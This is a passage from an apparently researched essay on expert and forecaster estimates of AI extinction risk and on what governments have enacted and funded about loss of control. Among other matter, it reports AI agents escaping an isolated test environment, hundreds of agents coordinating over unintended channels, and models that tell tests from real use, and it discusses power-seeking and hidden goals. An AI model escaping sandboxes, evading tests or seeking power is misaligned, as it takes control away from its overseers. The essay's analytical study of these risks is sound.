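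Field also asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that agents with very different goals would seek similar means, such as resources or their own survival. His detailed results show that 21% of experts knew the concept well or fairly well, 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name, and the rest knew a little. His summary instead gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. The gap in knowledge is still striking, because the concept is basic to the case that a superintelligence would be dangerous. These figures may overstate the experts' ignorance of the idea itself, since 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control.

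Experts who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in their answers. The correlation may not mean that learning about the arguments makes people worry, since people who already worry are more likely to read about them. The sample also included about ten safety researchers, most of whom Field found through a fellowship programme in AI safety. They were much more familiar with the concepts and much more concerned than everyone else, so they could explain much of the correlation.

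A better test is to give people the arguments and see whether they change their minds. Field had each participant read one of four short texts: three warnings about AI and one ordinary news article about it. Concern rose slightly, but the change was not statistically significant. With only 87 people split among four texts, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect, and people learn little from a few minutes of reading.

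The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how people make predictions, gave sceptics much more exposure to the arguments. Its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project that brought together 11 people who thought an existential catastrophe from AI unlikely and 11 who were concerned about it. They spent eight weeks on the question, and the median sceptic put in 80 hours, so unfamiliarity with the arguments cannot explain the sceptics' views.

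Selection certainly raises the estimates of some groups. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% from an audience at Harvard before the event started. Almost the same question gave a mean of 16.2% in the AI Impacts survey. In February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. People join that field because they find the arguments convincing, so its members would be worried whether or not the arguments were sound.

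Many ordinary AI researchers have never studied existential risk, which probably explains part of their indifference to it, but unfamiliarity does not explain why well-informed sceptics give low estimates. Specialists in existential risk are much more pessimistic than their colleagues because people who already worry about it are more likely to enter the field. This selection effect is a weak explanation for the AI Impacts results, because the respondents came from the whole of machine learning.

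### Forecasting tournaments and panels

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity that compared the forecasts of 89 experts with those of 80 "superforecasters", who had exceptionally accurate records in earlier contests. Participants made, debated and revised their forecasts, and could earn rewards for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

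Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster 0.38%. The two groups' estimates hardly converged over months of debate. Estimates also varied hugely within each group. Excluding the seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%.

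In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute has since checked the first forecasts against events. Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers, and superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on them overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and experts 8.6%. Across four such milestones, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

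The superforecasters' low figure for extinction must depend partly on how soon they expected powerful AI, and they underestimated the pace of progress. But the institute found no correlation between beliefs about existential risk and accuracy on the short-term questions, such as when AI would win medals in mathematics. The experts' better short-term forecasts are therefore weak evidence that they are also more trustworthy on extinction.

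The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a panel that answers new questions every few months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, recommends asking the same people repeatedly because it helps separate real changes of mind from noise. In May and June 2026 the institute asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate answers for a world where AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and one where it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

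| Median forecast for 2100 | AI kills more than 10% of people | AI causes extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 12% | 3% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | 2% | – |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | 10% | – |

To get a single figure for 2026, one must decide how likely rapid progress is. Someone who gave it one chance in four, and treated slow progress as the only alternative, would arrive at

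0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%

and someone who was sure of it would say 10%. The experts themselves do not expect AI to advance that fast. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert's date for AI that beats most professionals at all mainly non-physical work was 2050, assuming that it comes this century. There is no sign that four years of surprising progress have made experts more pessimistic about catastrophe, although the institute did not ask the same people in 2022 and 2026.

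A catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity might not be existential, and some surveys count far smaller harms as catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which experts see each other's anonymous reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. The experts thought that 18 of the 24 risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody takes new precautions. For AI with dangerous capabilities, their estimate was 21.5%.

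In this study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or severe damage to something intangible such as democracy, so a single very bad cyberattack could qualify. The numbers look alarming next to those from the tournament, but the two aren't directly comparable. The study is good evidence that experts expect serious harm soon, but it provides almost no evidence about extinction.

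### Estimates from inside the field

Well-known people in AI often give much higher figures than the typical expert in a survey. Ball notes that Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% "not unreasonable". *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10% to 25% chance that something goes badly wrong on the scale of civilisation.

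The notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, an essay by the mathematician Klainerman (2026), include two other estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

These statements refer to different outcomes. Irving and Williams meant extinction, while Amodei's figure covers anything that goes badly wrong on the scale of civilisation. Others in the field estimate the chance that AI takes over, which need not kill everyone. One safety researcher puts the chance of takeover within ten years at 35%, and mostly agrees with a colleague's guess that extinction would eventually follow about a quarter of the time. That makes the chance of extinction by this route about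 9%. Williams's figure also depends on governments and companies doing nothing, so it is partly an argument for intervention.

People inside AI companies know about systems the public has not seen, which is a reason to take them seriously. But they are not a random sample. Many chose to work on safety because they were already afraid, and journalists have little reason to report an engineer who thinks the risk is one in a thousand. O'Donovan and colleagues add that, according to sociologists, the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. Insiders' estimates establish that fear of extinction is sincere and common among some very capable people, but not how common it is among their colleagues. The estimates are also not independent, since most of these people have read the same arguments.

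### Arguments for a low probability

Some sceptical arguments look weaker now than when they were made. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, November 2025) argued that AI models were still "narrow, statistically trained artefacts" and that progress was slowing, since gains on a popular test of general knowledge had shrunk from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But gains on any test shrink as scores approach 100%, and models that solve famous mathematical problems and write most of the leading laboratories' software are not narrow in any useful sense. El Louadi also argued that no AI had ever improved itself for long without people directing the process. That claim looks stronger today, because people still direct AI research even though AI does more and more of it. However, a superintelligence could be dangerous even if people had directed every step of its development.

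The philosopher David Thorstad has a much stronger argument, which would hold despite almost any advance in capabilities. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he accepts that power would help an AI achieve nearly any goal, but argues that this does not mean the AI would pursue power, let alone enough to disempower humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI would have to be almost completely indifferent to human beings to accept ruining them for its goals, and ordinary misalignment, such as valuing green tea slightly too much, would not be enough.

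Developers might create such indifference by accident if they had to write an AI's goals as simple instructions. The standard example is a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible that gives everyone tumours so it can run more trials. When Thorstad proposed this plan to GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, it refused on the grounds that the aim was to save lives and reduce suffering. He thinks systems with a much better grasp of morality are unlikely to make cruder mistakes than GPT-4o.

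Thorstad also challenges mathematical attempts to prove that AI would seek power. The best-known result, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, concerns an agent that can either shut down, which leads to a single outcome, or carry on, which leads to many. Under most ways of assigning values to the outcomes, the agent does better by carrying on. Thorstad replaces the shutdown with "Dreamland", a large collection of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same reasoning implies that most agents would go there. So either there is an easy way to make AI safe, or counting possible outcomes is a poor guide to what a trained agent will pursue. Thorstad prefers the second conclusion, which seems right.

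Thorstad's argument weakens one important reason to expect catastrophe, but it doesn't show that catastrophe is improbable. GPT-4o's reply shows that a model can recognise the right answer to a moral question, but a system can know what people want without caring about it. Thorstad acknowledges that an AI with catastrophic goals would have good reason to hide them. A single ruthless AI could also cause a disaster if it were powerful enough, and Nielsen's doomsday cult would not need a ruthless AI.

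Some members of the 2026 panel expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into imposing protections before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Societies often learn from accidents, but the argument is weakest in the scenario that worries people most, a rapid advance to superintelligence. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that rapid progress leaves less time to adapt. A superintelligence that could plan ahead would also have no reason to give a warning.

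Thorstad's paper also helps to explain why informed people end up so far apart. He sets out a well-known version of the case for catastrophe, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, as six claims: powerful AI agents will become possible; people will have strong incentives to build them; aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive; some misaligned ones will seek power over people; this will grow until humanity has lost all power; and that loss will be an existential catastrophe. To get the probability of the whole story, one multiplies the probability of each claim, given that the earlier ones are true. A person who gives every claim 80% gets

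0.8⁶ ≈ 26%

while a person who gives every claim 50% gets

0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

and at 40% the result is 0.4%, almost exactly the superforecasters' figure for extinction. None of these people thinks any single step is absurd, and no experiment yet done could tell them which is right. But on a world population of eight billion, even the superforecasters' 0.38% is an expected loss of about 30 million lives.

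## What governments have enacted, funded and written into their risk assessments

Governments routinely plan for dangers much smaller than an expected loss of 30 million lives. Their laws, budgets and risk assessments are mostly public, so anyone can check the claim that they ignore the danger from AI. By December 2026, Britain, China, the European Union and California had all acknowledged in official texts that people might lose control of AI, meaning they could no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a system. But hardly any of these texts mention human extinction, and the existing legal duties are mostly to write plans and report accidents.

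### Risk assessments

Britain keeps a classified assessment of the most serious risks to the country and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. The register gives each acute risk, such as a flood or a terrorist attack, a scenario with scores for likelihood and impact, so that emergency planners can prepare. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) separately covers 26 slower problems. It gives AI four pages, next to entries on the dominance of global technology companies and on reliance on digital platforms.

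In February 2026 an MP asked the Cabinet Office to put loss-of-control scenarios into the next register. The minister, Dan Jarvis, replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the government kept all risks under review (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Eight days later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in another answer, also on the Parallel Parliament site, that "many experts" took loss of control seriously. The new register came out in July with seven additional risks. Defence Online (2026) lists interference in the democratic process and a range of cyber threats among them, and describes AI as making cyberattacks more sophisticated and more common.

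A low probability would be a poor reason to leave loss of control out of such a register. In past editions the bottom band for likelihood was anything below 0.2%, and the top band for deaths was anything above 1,000. Spreading the superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction evenly over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100 gives a chance in any five years of

0.38% × 5 ÷ 78 ≈ 0.024%

which belongs in the bottom band for likelihood and the top band for deaths. With 69 million people in Britain, it amounts to about 17,000 expected deaths. A better reason for the omission is that the register's readers could do little about the risk. A county council can stockpile sandbags, but it cannot restrain a superintelligence. Still, smaller accidents might be worth rehearsing, such as an AI agent that copies itself through hospital networks, and a scenario like that would cost very little to write.

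In December 2022, the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a defence bill. The Act defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, which is narrower than Bostrom's definition. The threats it covers include emerging technologies, pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids. It orders the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency to assess the global catastrophic and existential risks of the next 30 years, and to repeat the assessment every ten years. They must also plan how to meet civilians' basic needs after a catastrophe, but the Act places no restrictions on the people who create the risks.

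The RAND Corporation, a research institute that does a lot of work for the American government, published the resulting assessment in October 2024. AI was one of the six hazards it covered, and the researchers treated it largely as something that could make other catastrophes, such as nuclear war and pandemics, worse or more likely. The American government has therefore formally considered the danger at least once. But ten years is a long gap between assessments of AI, since the first one already predates today's AI agents.

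The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, contains the fullest official treatment of loss of control. World leaders asked for the series at a summit in Britain in 2023. China, India, the EU and the UN nominated people to the advisory panel, but the United States is not on the panel's list of nominating countries. Loss of control takes up eight of the roughly fifty pages on risks. ASIS, an association of security professionals, summarises loss of control as a "hypothesized" situation in which at least one system operates beyond anyone's control. The House of Lords Library, which briefs members of Britain's upper house, similarly says that experts have found theoretical routes to loss of control, but that it is uncertain how likely or how harmful it would be.

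Bengio and colleagues think policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. They also report that AI models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. This weakens the case for waiting, because tests may become less reliable as models improve. Their mandate requires them to make no policy recommendations, so governments have a shared description of the danger but no shared advice about it.

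### Institutes and their budgets

Britain and the United States both announced an AI Safety Institute in November 2023. Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, and in June the American one, part of the federal standards agency, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both belong to an international network whose original name also included "AI safety institutes". According to a government answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain chairs it.

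The American commerce secretary presented the renaming as a break with regulation, but in Britain the work on loss of control continued. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), is one of the bluntest official warnings so far. The prime minister read parts of it aloud at a parliamentary committee on 30 November, according to the transcript published in Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The directors believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that they, the directors, could not tell whether AI might eventually do this with no human involvement. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for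 global action* (2026) quotes another passage, on whether current safety techniques will work for much more capable systems: "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate".

In 2025 Britain's AISI put its funding at £66 million a year, or about £1 for each person in Britain. Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million for 2024, or about three cents per American. The EU's AI Office has more than 125 staff, but many of them work on matters other than safety. In 2025 the European Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for help assessing dangerous models, including for loss of control.

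Governments spend far more on promoting AI than on AI safety. Britain's 2025 Spending Review set aside £2 billion over four years for its plan to expand computing power and the use of AI. That is roughly £500 million a year, or seven to eight times AISI's budget. American civilian agencies spend around $3 billion a year on AI research, about 300 times what Congress allowed the safety institute, although a little of that research is about safety. The EU announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres the same month Britain renamed its institute.

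These ratios are evidence of resource neglect, but they exaggerate it because supercomputers cost more than inspectors. A country could test every leading model thoroughly for much less than it costs to train one. The American figure of $10 million is harder to defend, because most of the leading companies are American and the money would pay for only about 40 people at the $250,000 per person used earlier to estimate the field's costs.

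British spending rose in the autumn of 2026. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament on 7 September that the government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biological threats and the other on responding to incidents involving AI agents. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) mentions another £500 million in the Budget for testing advanced AI, cyber defences that use AI, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. No one outside government can tell how much of that £500 million will go to work on loss of control, and most of it could reasonably go to ordinary cybersecurity. The clearest British commitment to research on controlling future systems is much smaller, a £15 million fund for alignment research that AISI and its partners started in July 2025.

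### Laws

None of the main AI laws makes human extinction a legal test. Three of the four in the table cover loss of control.

| Law | Loss of control | Main duties of the largest developers | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Yes | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents | $1 million per violation |
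| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | No | Identify and reduce risks of the largest models | 30 million won (about $20,000) |

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published by the Commission in July 2025, has the most detailed provisions. It requires developers of the most powerful models to always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It lists deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and power-seeking among the possible sources of loss of control. These are the main elements of MIRI's case, so European regulators are plainly aware of it.

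The code also comes closest to imposing a duty to stop. Developers must not go ahead with a model that exceeds an acceptable level of risk, but they set that level themselves in advance, subject to the Commission's view of whether it is adequate. Companies can also decline to sign the code, as Meta did, and show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

California's law, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition covers harm from a model evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must tell the state's emergency office about critical incidents within 15 days. They must also report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, if this happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. These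 reports are sensible early warnings. However, the strictest rules apply to companies with revenue above $500 million, for which the maximum fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. That would do little to deter a company that expected to gain a lot from ignoring the law.

New York's law takes effect in January 2027. State AI laws also face federal opposition. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

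Federal policy relies on voluntary cooperation. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess advanced models before release, according to Cameron (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. Williams (2026), in *Trump's new AI executive order*, describes the process as voluntary and says the review covers national security risks. The review could catch a model that helps people build weapons, but it would do less about a system that becomes dangerous inside the laboratory, before the developer considers releasing it.

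British policy has the same gap. When Lord Goldsmith asked about the dangers of superintelligent AI, the government replied that existing regulators oversee most AI systems "at the point of use", according to the UK Parliament record. But three weeks earlier, Narayan had told Parliament about a series of incidents that summer in which AI agents went beyond what their operators intended, all during testing or development. One agent used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days over unintended channels. One of the incidents occurred at AISI.

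Narayan argued that these incidents looked worse than they were. Some developers had deliberately weakened the safeguards, some of the tasks were impossible, and normal security practice would almost certainly have prevented every incident. That is reassuring about present systems, but it also means that skilled organisations, including the government's own testers, had not followed normal security practice.

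### From Bletchley to the G20

Politicians discussed extinction more openly in 2023 than they do in most official texts today. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the Center for AI Safety's sentence about extinction to the European Parliament that September. In November, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park in England and signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or unintentional.

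Later summits had other priorities, and their names changed accordingly. Bletchley was the AI Safety Summit, but Paris hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025 and New Delhi the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. In Paris the American vice president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. Diplomacy did produce a real result at the Seoul summit in May 2024, where 16 companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025, though most risk management is still voluntary.

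India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, also gave safety a broader meaning in a foreword to the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues. He thinks safety in India and other developing countries is closely tied to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data. These are legitimate concerns for a country that mostly uses other countries' models, but they leave less time at a summit to discuss loss of control. Vaishnaw also called the world's methods of managing AI risk "still immature".

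In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel assesses AI's opportunities as well as its risks, and its mandate excludes military uses. It could provide expertise to countries without their own institutes, but it cannot inspect laboratories or stop projects.

China takes part in this diplomacy, and its officials have described loss of control in stronger terms than most Western governments have. China's cybersecurity standards committee warned in a September 2024 framework that AI might acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and try to seize control from humans. China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, also covers AI security incidents. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI would "always remain under human control". But when Amodei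 proposed in September 2026 that laboratories slow down, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson replied that "fearmongering" and "vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI.

None of this shows that China would stop at a dangerous threshold, and the framework is guidance with no penalties. But the evidence undermines the claim that negotiating is pointless because Beijing does not recognise the problem. Xi and President Biden also set a small precedent for agreement in November 2024, when they affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

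Britain has offered to lead a new attempt. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants the members to agree a "Manchester Compact". He has proposed four principles: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check developers' work; and AI should do good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. He told the committee that the experts might work inside the laboratories. AISI will publish details of possible international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Burnham will also chair a new cabinet committee on AI.

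Burnham admits that the world cannot wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027, but so far he has offered only principles. The second and third resemble existing duties in Europe and California. The first, to guarantee human control of systems, is far more ambitious, because his own institute has no reliable evidence that current techniques could provide it. Taken literally, this principle would rule out building any system that developers could not show to be controllable, though Burnham has not said he means it literally.

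### Calls to prohibit superintelligence

Campaigners want governments to go much further than disclosure. In October 2025 a public statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would cap the size of training runs and restrict some research, and governments would track AI chips to check that others comply. Nuclear agreements rely on similar checks, but software is easier to hide than a uranium plant, and better algorithms would gradually let developers do more under any cap.

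Proposals to ban superintelligence reached legislatures in 2026. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports bills in both the United States and Britain. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, put forward the British bill on 8 September. It would prohibit "the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence systems". *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter in support from more than 70 MPs and peers of several parties, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti leads, published the letter.

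The signatories make up about one in twenty members of the two Houses. This is a lot for such a radical proposal, but far too few to pass a law against the government's wishes. Sobel introduced the bill under a procedure that gives backbench MPs a few minutes to argue for a new law. Such bills very rarely pass without government support, and the government said this one was not the right approach.

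Ben Lake, an MP from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, also wanted Britain to restrict superintelligence and seek an international agreement. Mansfield (2026), in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*, expected him to argue for this on 26 October. Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, still described the debate as upcoming on 18 November, so it may have been postponed. If Davies is right that this was the first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI, it came three years after the Bletchley summit.

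No one seems to keep a full count of American politicians who have spoken about extinction or superintelligence. The nearest thing is If Anyone Builds It's *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, a page accompanying a book by two MIRI researchers, which lists eight statements by American politicians of both parties from the summer of 2025. In one, the speaker calls superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now". In another, the speaker fears that the race to be first in AI is also "the race to be the first to lose control". A third mentions only that some people in industry discuss superintelligence. Campaigners chose these examples, and Congress has 535 members, so the list shows that a politician can voice the worry and remain in the mainstream, but it doesn't show that the worry is common.

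The White House responded to that autumn's alarm with an accord, which Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, audits and oversight by their boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*), although the administration is considering some (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

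On the same day, Trump ordered officials to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). American officials who use the new term may therefore mean any AI at all, including a tax chatbot. From now on, mentions of superintelligence in federal documents will increase hugely for reasons unrelated to concern about extinction.

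### A race or a proportionate response

Governments may have heard warnings about the danger without believing them, so this record doesn't show that they have knowingly chosen to race anyway. American federal policy looks most like such a choice. According to the website for *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the country is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vance prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. But Trump played down the fears in September and pointed out that America was ahead of China. If he thinks extinction very unlikely and Chinese dominance quite likely, he is not knowingly gambling with human survival, although he may be badly wrong about the odds. American policy also goes beyond racing, since the 2025 action plan recommends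 investing in research on interpretability and control.

Alternatively, governments may have responded in proportion to uncertain evidence. British policy gives this some support, because it has changed as evidence came in. AI agents escaped their limits in the summer, and in September Narayan described new funding for incident response. AISI's directors wrote their letter on 29 November, and Burnham called for international guardrails the next day. The two oldest objections to strict rules, that no one has observed a loss of control and that forecasters disagree widely about it, are also reasonable.

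Proportionality is a weaker defence of what governments have not done. Uncertainty about the risk can justify holding off on drastic measures, but governments should still take small precautions, such as writing a scenario for emergency planners, adding a few experts at CAISI, and agreeing in advance what evidence would justify halting a project. No major government has published such a threshold outside the EU code, under which companies set the level themselves. Without one, an official who receives an alarming result must work out what it means and persuade ministers to act while the company waits to continue.

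Some of the inconsistency may come from disagreement within government rather than from a choice or a judgement about evidence. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, finds that the British government is struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address. In his own argument to the committee, Burnham moved between AI that improves itself beyond human control and a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he suspected AI tools had made possible. He also said there were more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Cyberattacks will probably attract most of the new money, because they have victims and a government agency knows how to deal with them. Some of that money could still help prevent loss of control, since a secure laboratory is also harder for an AI to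 escape from.

Public documents may understate or overstate what governments are doing to reduce the risk. Britain's full risk assessment is classified, and the armed forces and intelligence services of several countries may have plans for a loss of control that they would never publish. Classified programmes might also be speeding up the race. Enforcement is just as hard to judge. The EU's power to fine developers of general-purpose models dates only from August 2026. California keeps companies' incident reports confidential, and its emergency office will publish its first anonymous summary in 2027. During the committee hearing, the MP Liam Byrne complained that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Even Parliament, then, may not know how well the voluntary system works.

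Secret plans would not fill the most important gap, however, because a company cannot comply with a limit it doesn't know about, and a rival country cannot match a commitment it hasn't seen. Governments no longer ignore loss of control, and Britain's prime minister has taken up the subject himself. But they have mostly let the companies building the technology decide how much risk is acceptable.

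## Why governments may underinvest, and how asteroids and biological weapons fared

A government could believe the warnings about superintelligence and still decide that preventing the danger was not worth its own money. Safety from extinction is a global public good, which means that every country benefits whether or not it pays, and one country's benefit doesn't reduce another's. Bostrom points out that such goods tend to be undersupplied because whoever provides them gets only a small part of the benefit.

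### The public-goods argument

Suppose a measure costs $100 billion and reduces the risk of extinction by an amount worth $1 trillion to the world. A world government would buy it. A single country that receives 4% of the benefit would gain

0.04 × $1 trillion = $40 billion

which is less than the $100 billion cost, so it declines. If 25 such countries all reason this way, nobody buys the measure and the world forgoes a net gain of $900 billion.

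The countries could split the bill, paying $4 billion each for a benefit of $40 billion each. But a country that paid nothing while the others went ahead would still get its $40 billion, so each has a reason to leave it to the rest to pay, which economists call free-riding. This is less of a problem when the measure is a single indivisible project, because three of the countries could pay about $33 billion each and still gain, and none of the three could drop out without losing the project. Free-riding is worst when every extra dollar helps a little, as it might with research. In this example, each dollar brings the world $10 but returns only 40 cents to the country that spends it.

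*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to companies, which bear the costs of safety work but cannot capture most of its benefits. The paper also describes an exception, since some states may have enough at stake to provide a public good whatever the others do. In the example, any country with more than 10% of the benefit would pay the whole $100 billion itself. The United States has about 4% of the world's people but about a quarter of its income, so whether it would qualify depends on whether the benefit is measured by population or income. It would take a cost-benefit analysis to determine whether protection from AI passes this test for one nation.

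Bostrom thinks reducing existential risk is a harder case than most global public goods because future generations also benefit. If $950 billion of the $1 trillion benefit went to people not yet born, even a world government that cared only about its living citizens would refuse to spend $100 billion, because those citizens would gain only $50 billion. The unborn might gladly pay for their own existence, but they have no way to. On this part of the argument, the neglect is unwarranted only if future people's interests count.

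Countries do provide some global public goods. In Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, the economist Scott Barrett imagines that a massive asteroid will hit Earth in 25 years. One successful mission would save everyone, and Barrett is confident that a single country would pay for it if necessary. Eradicating smallpox was harder because every country had to eliminate the disease, and the last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977. Limiting climate change is harder still because it depends on the total effort of all countries.

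AI Impacts (2016) applied Barrett's categories to superintelligence. It compared the technical problem of making such a system safe to asteroid defence, since one country could solve it for everyone, but said that avoiding a race requires mutual restraint, as nuclear non-proliferation does. The comparison with asteroids seems too hopeful, because a technical solution protects people only if every developer able to build a superintelligence uses it. Blomquist and colleagues add that a country has a reason not to share safety research that also advances capabilities.

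### Why a shared danger might not stop a race

Doing nothing about climate change saves a country money, but ignoring the dangers of AI might also give it a decisive lead over its rivals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that countries benefit when others restrict dangerous AI but would rather keep their own advantages.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model this for RAND with two countries. Each can develop AGI at a normal pace or speed up by giving less priority to safety. The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives B. If either speeds up, both bear a cost c from the extra danger. When only one speeds up, the slower country still has a probability x of winning. Speeding up while the other holds back then pays if

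(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.2, the left side is 24. If c is 10, each country does better by speeding up, no matter what its rival does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both speed up and expect a payoff of 50, although both would have expected 60 at the normal pace. If c is 50, a country should hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, but speed up if it expects its rival to speed up, because the rival would then create the danger anyway. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation would require a shared view of the risks and a way for each country to check what the other is doing.

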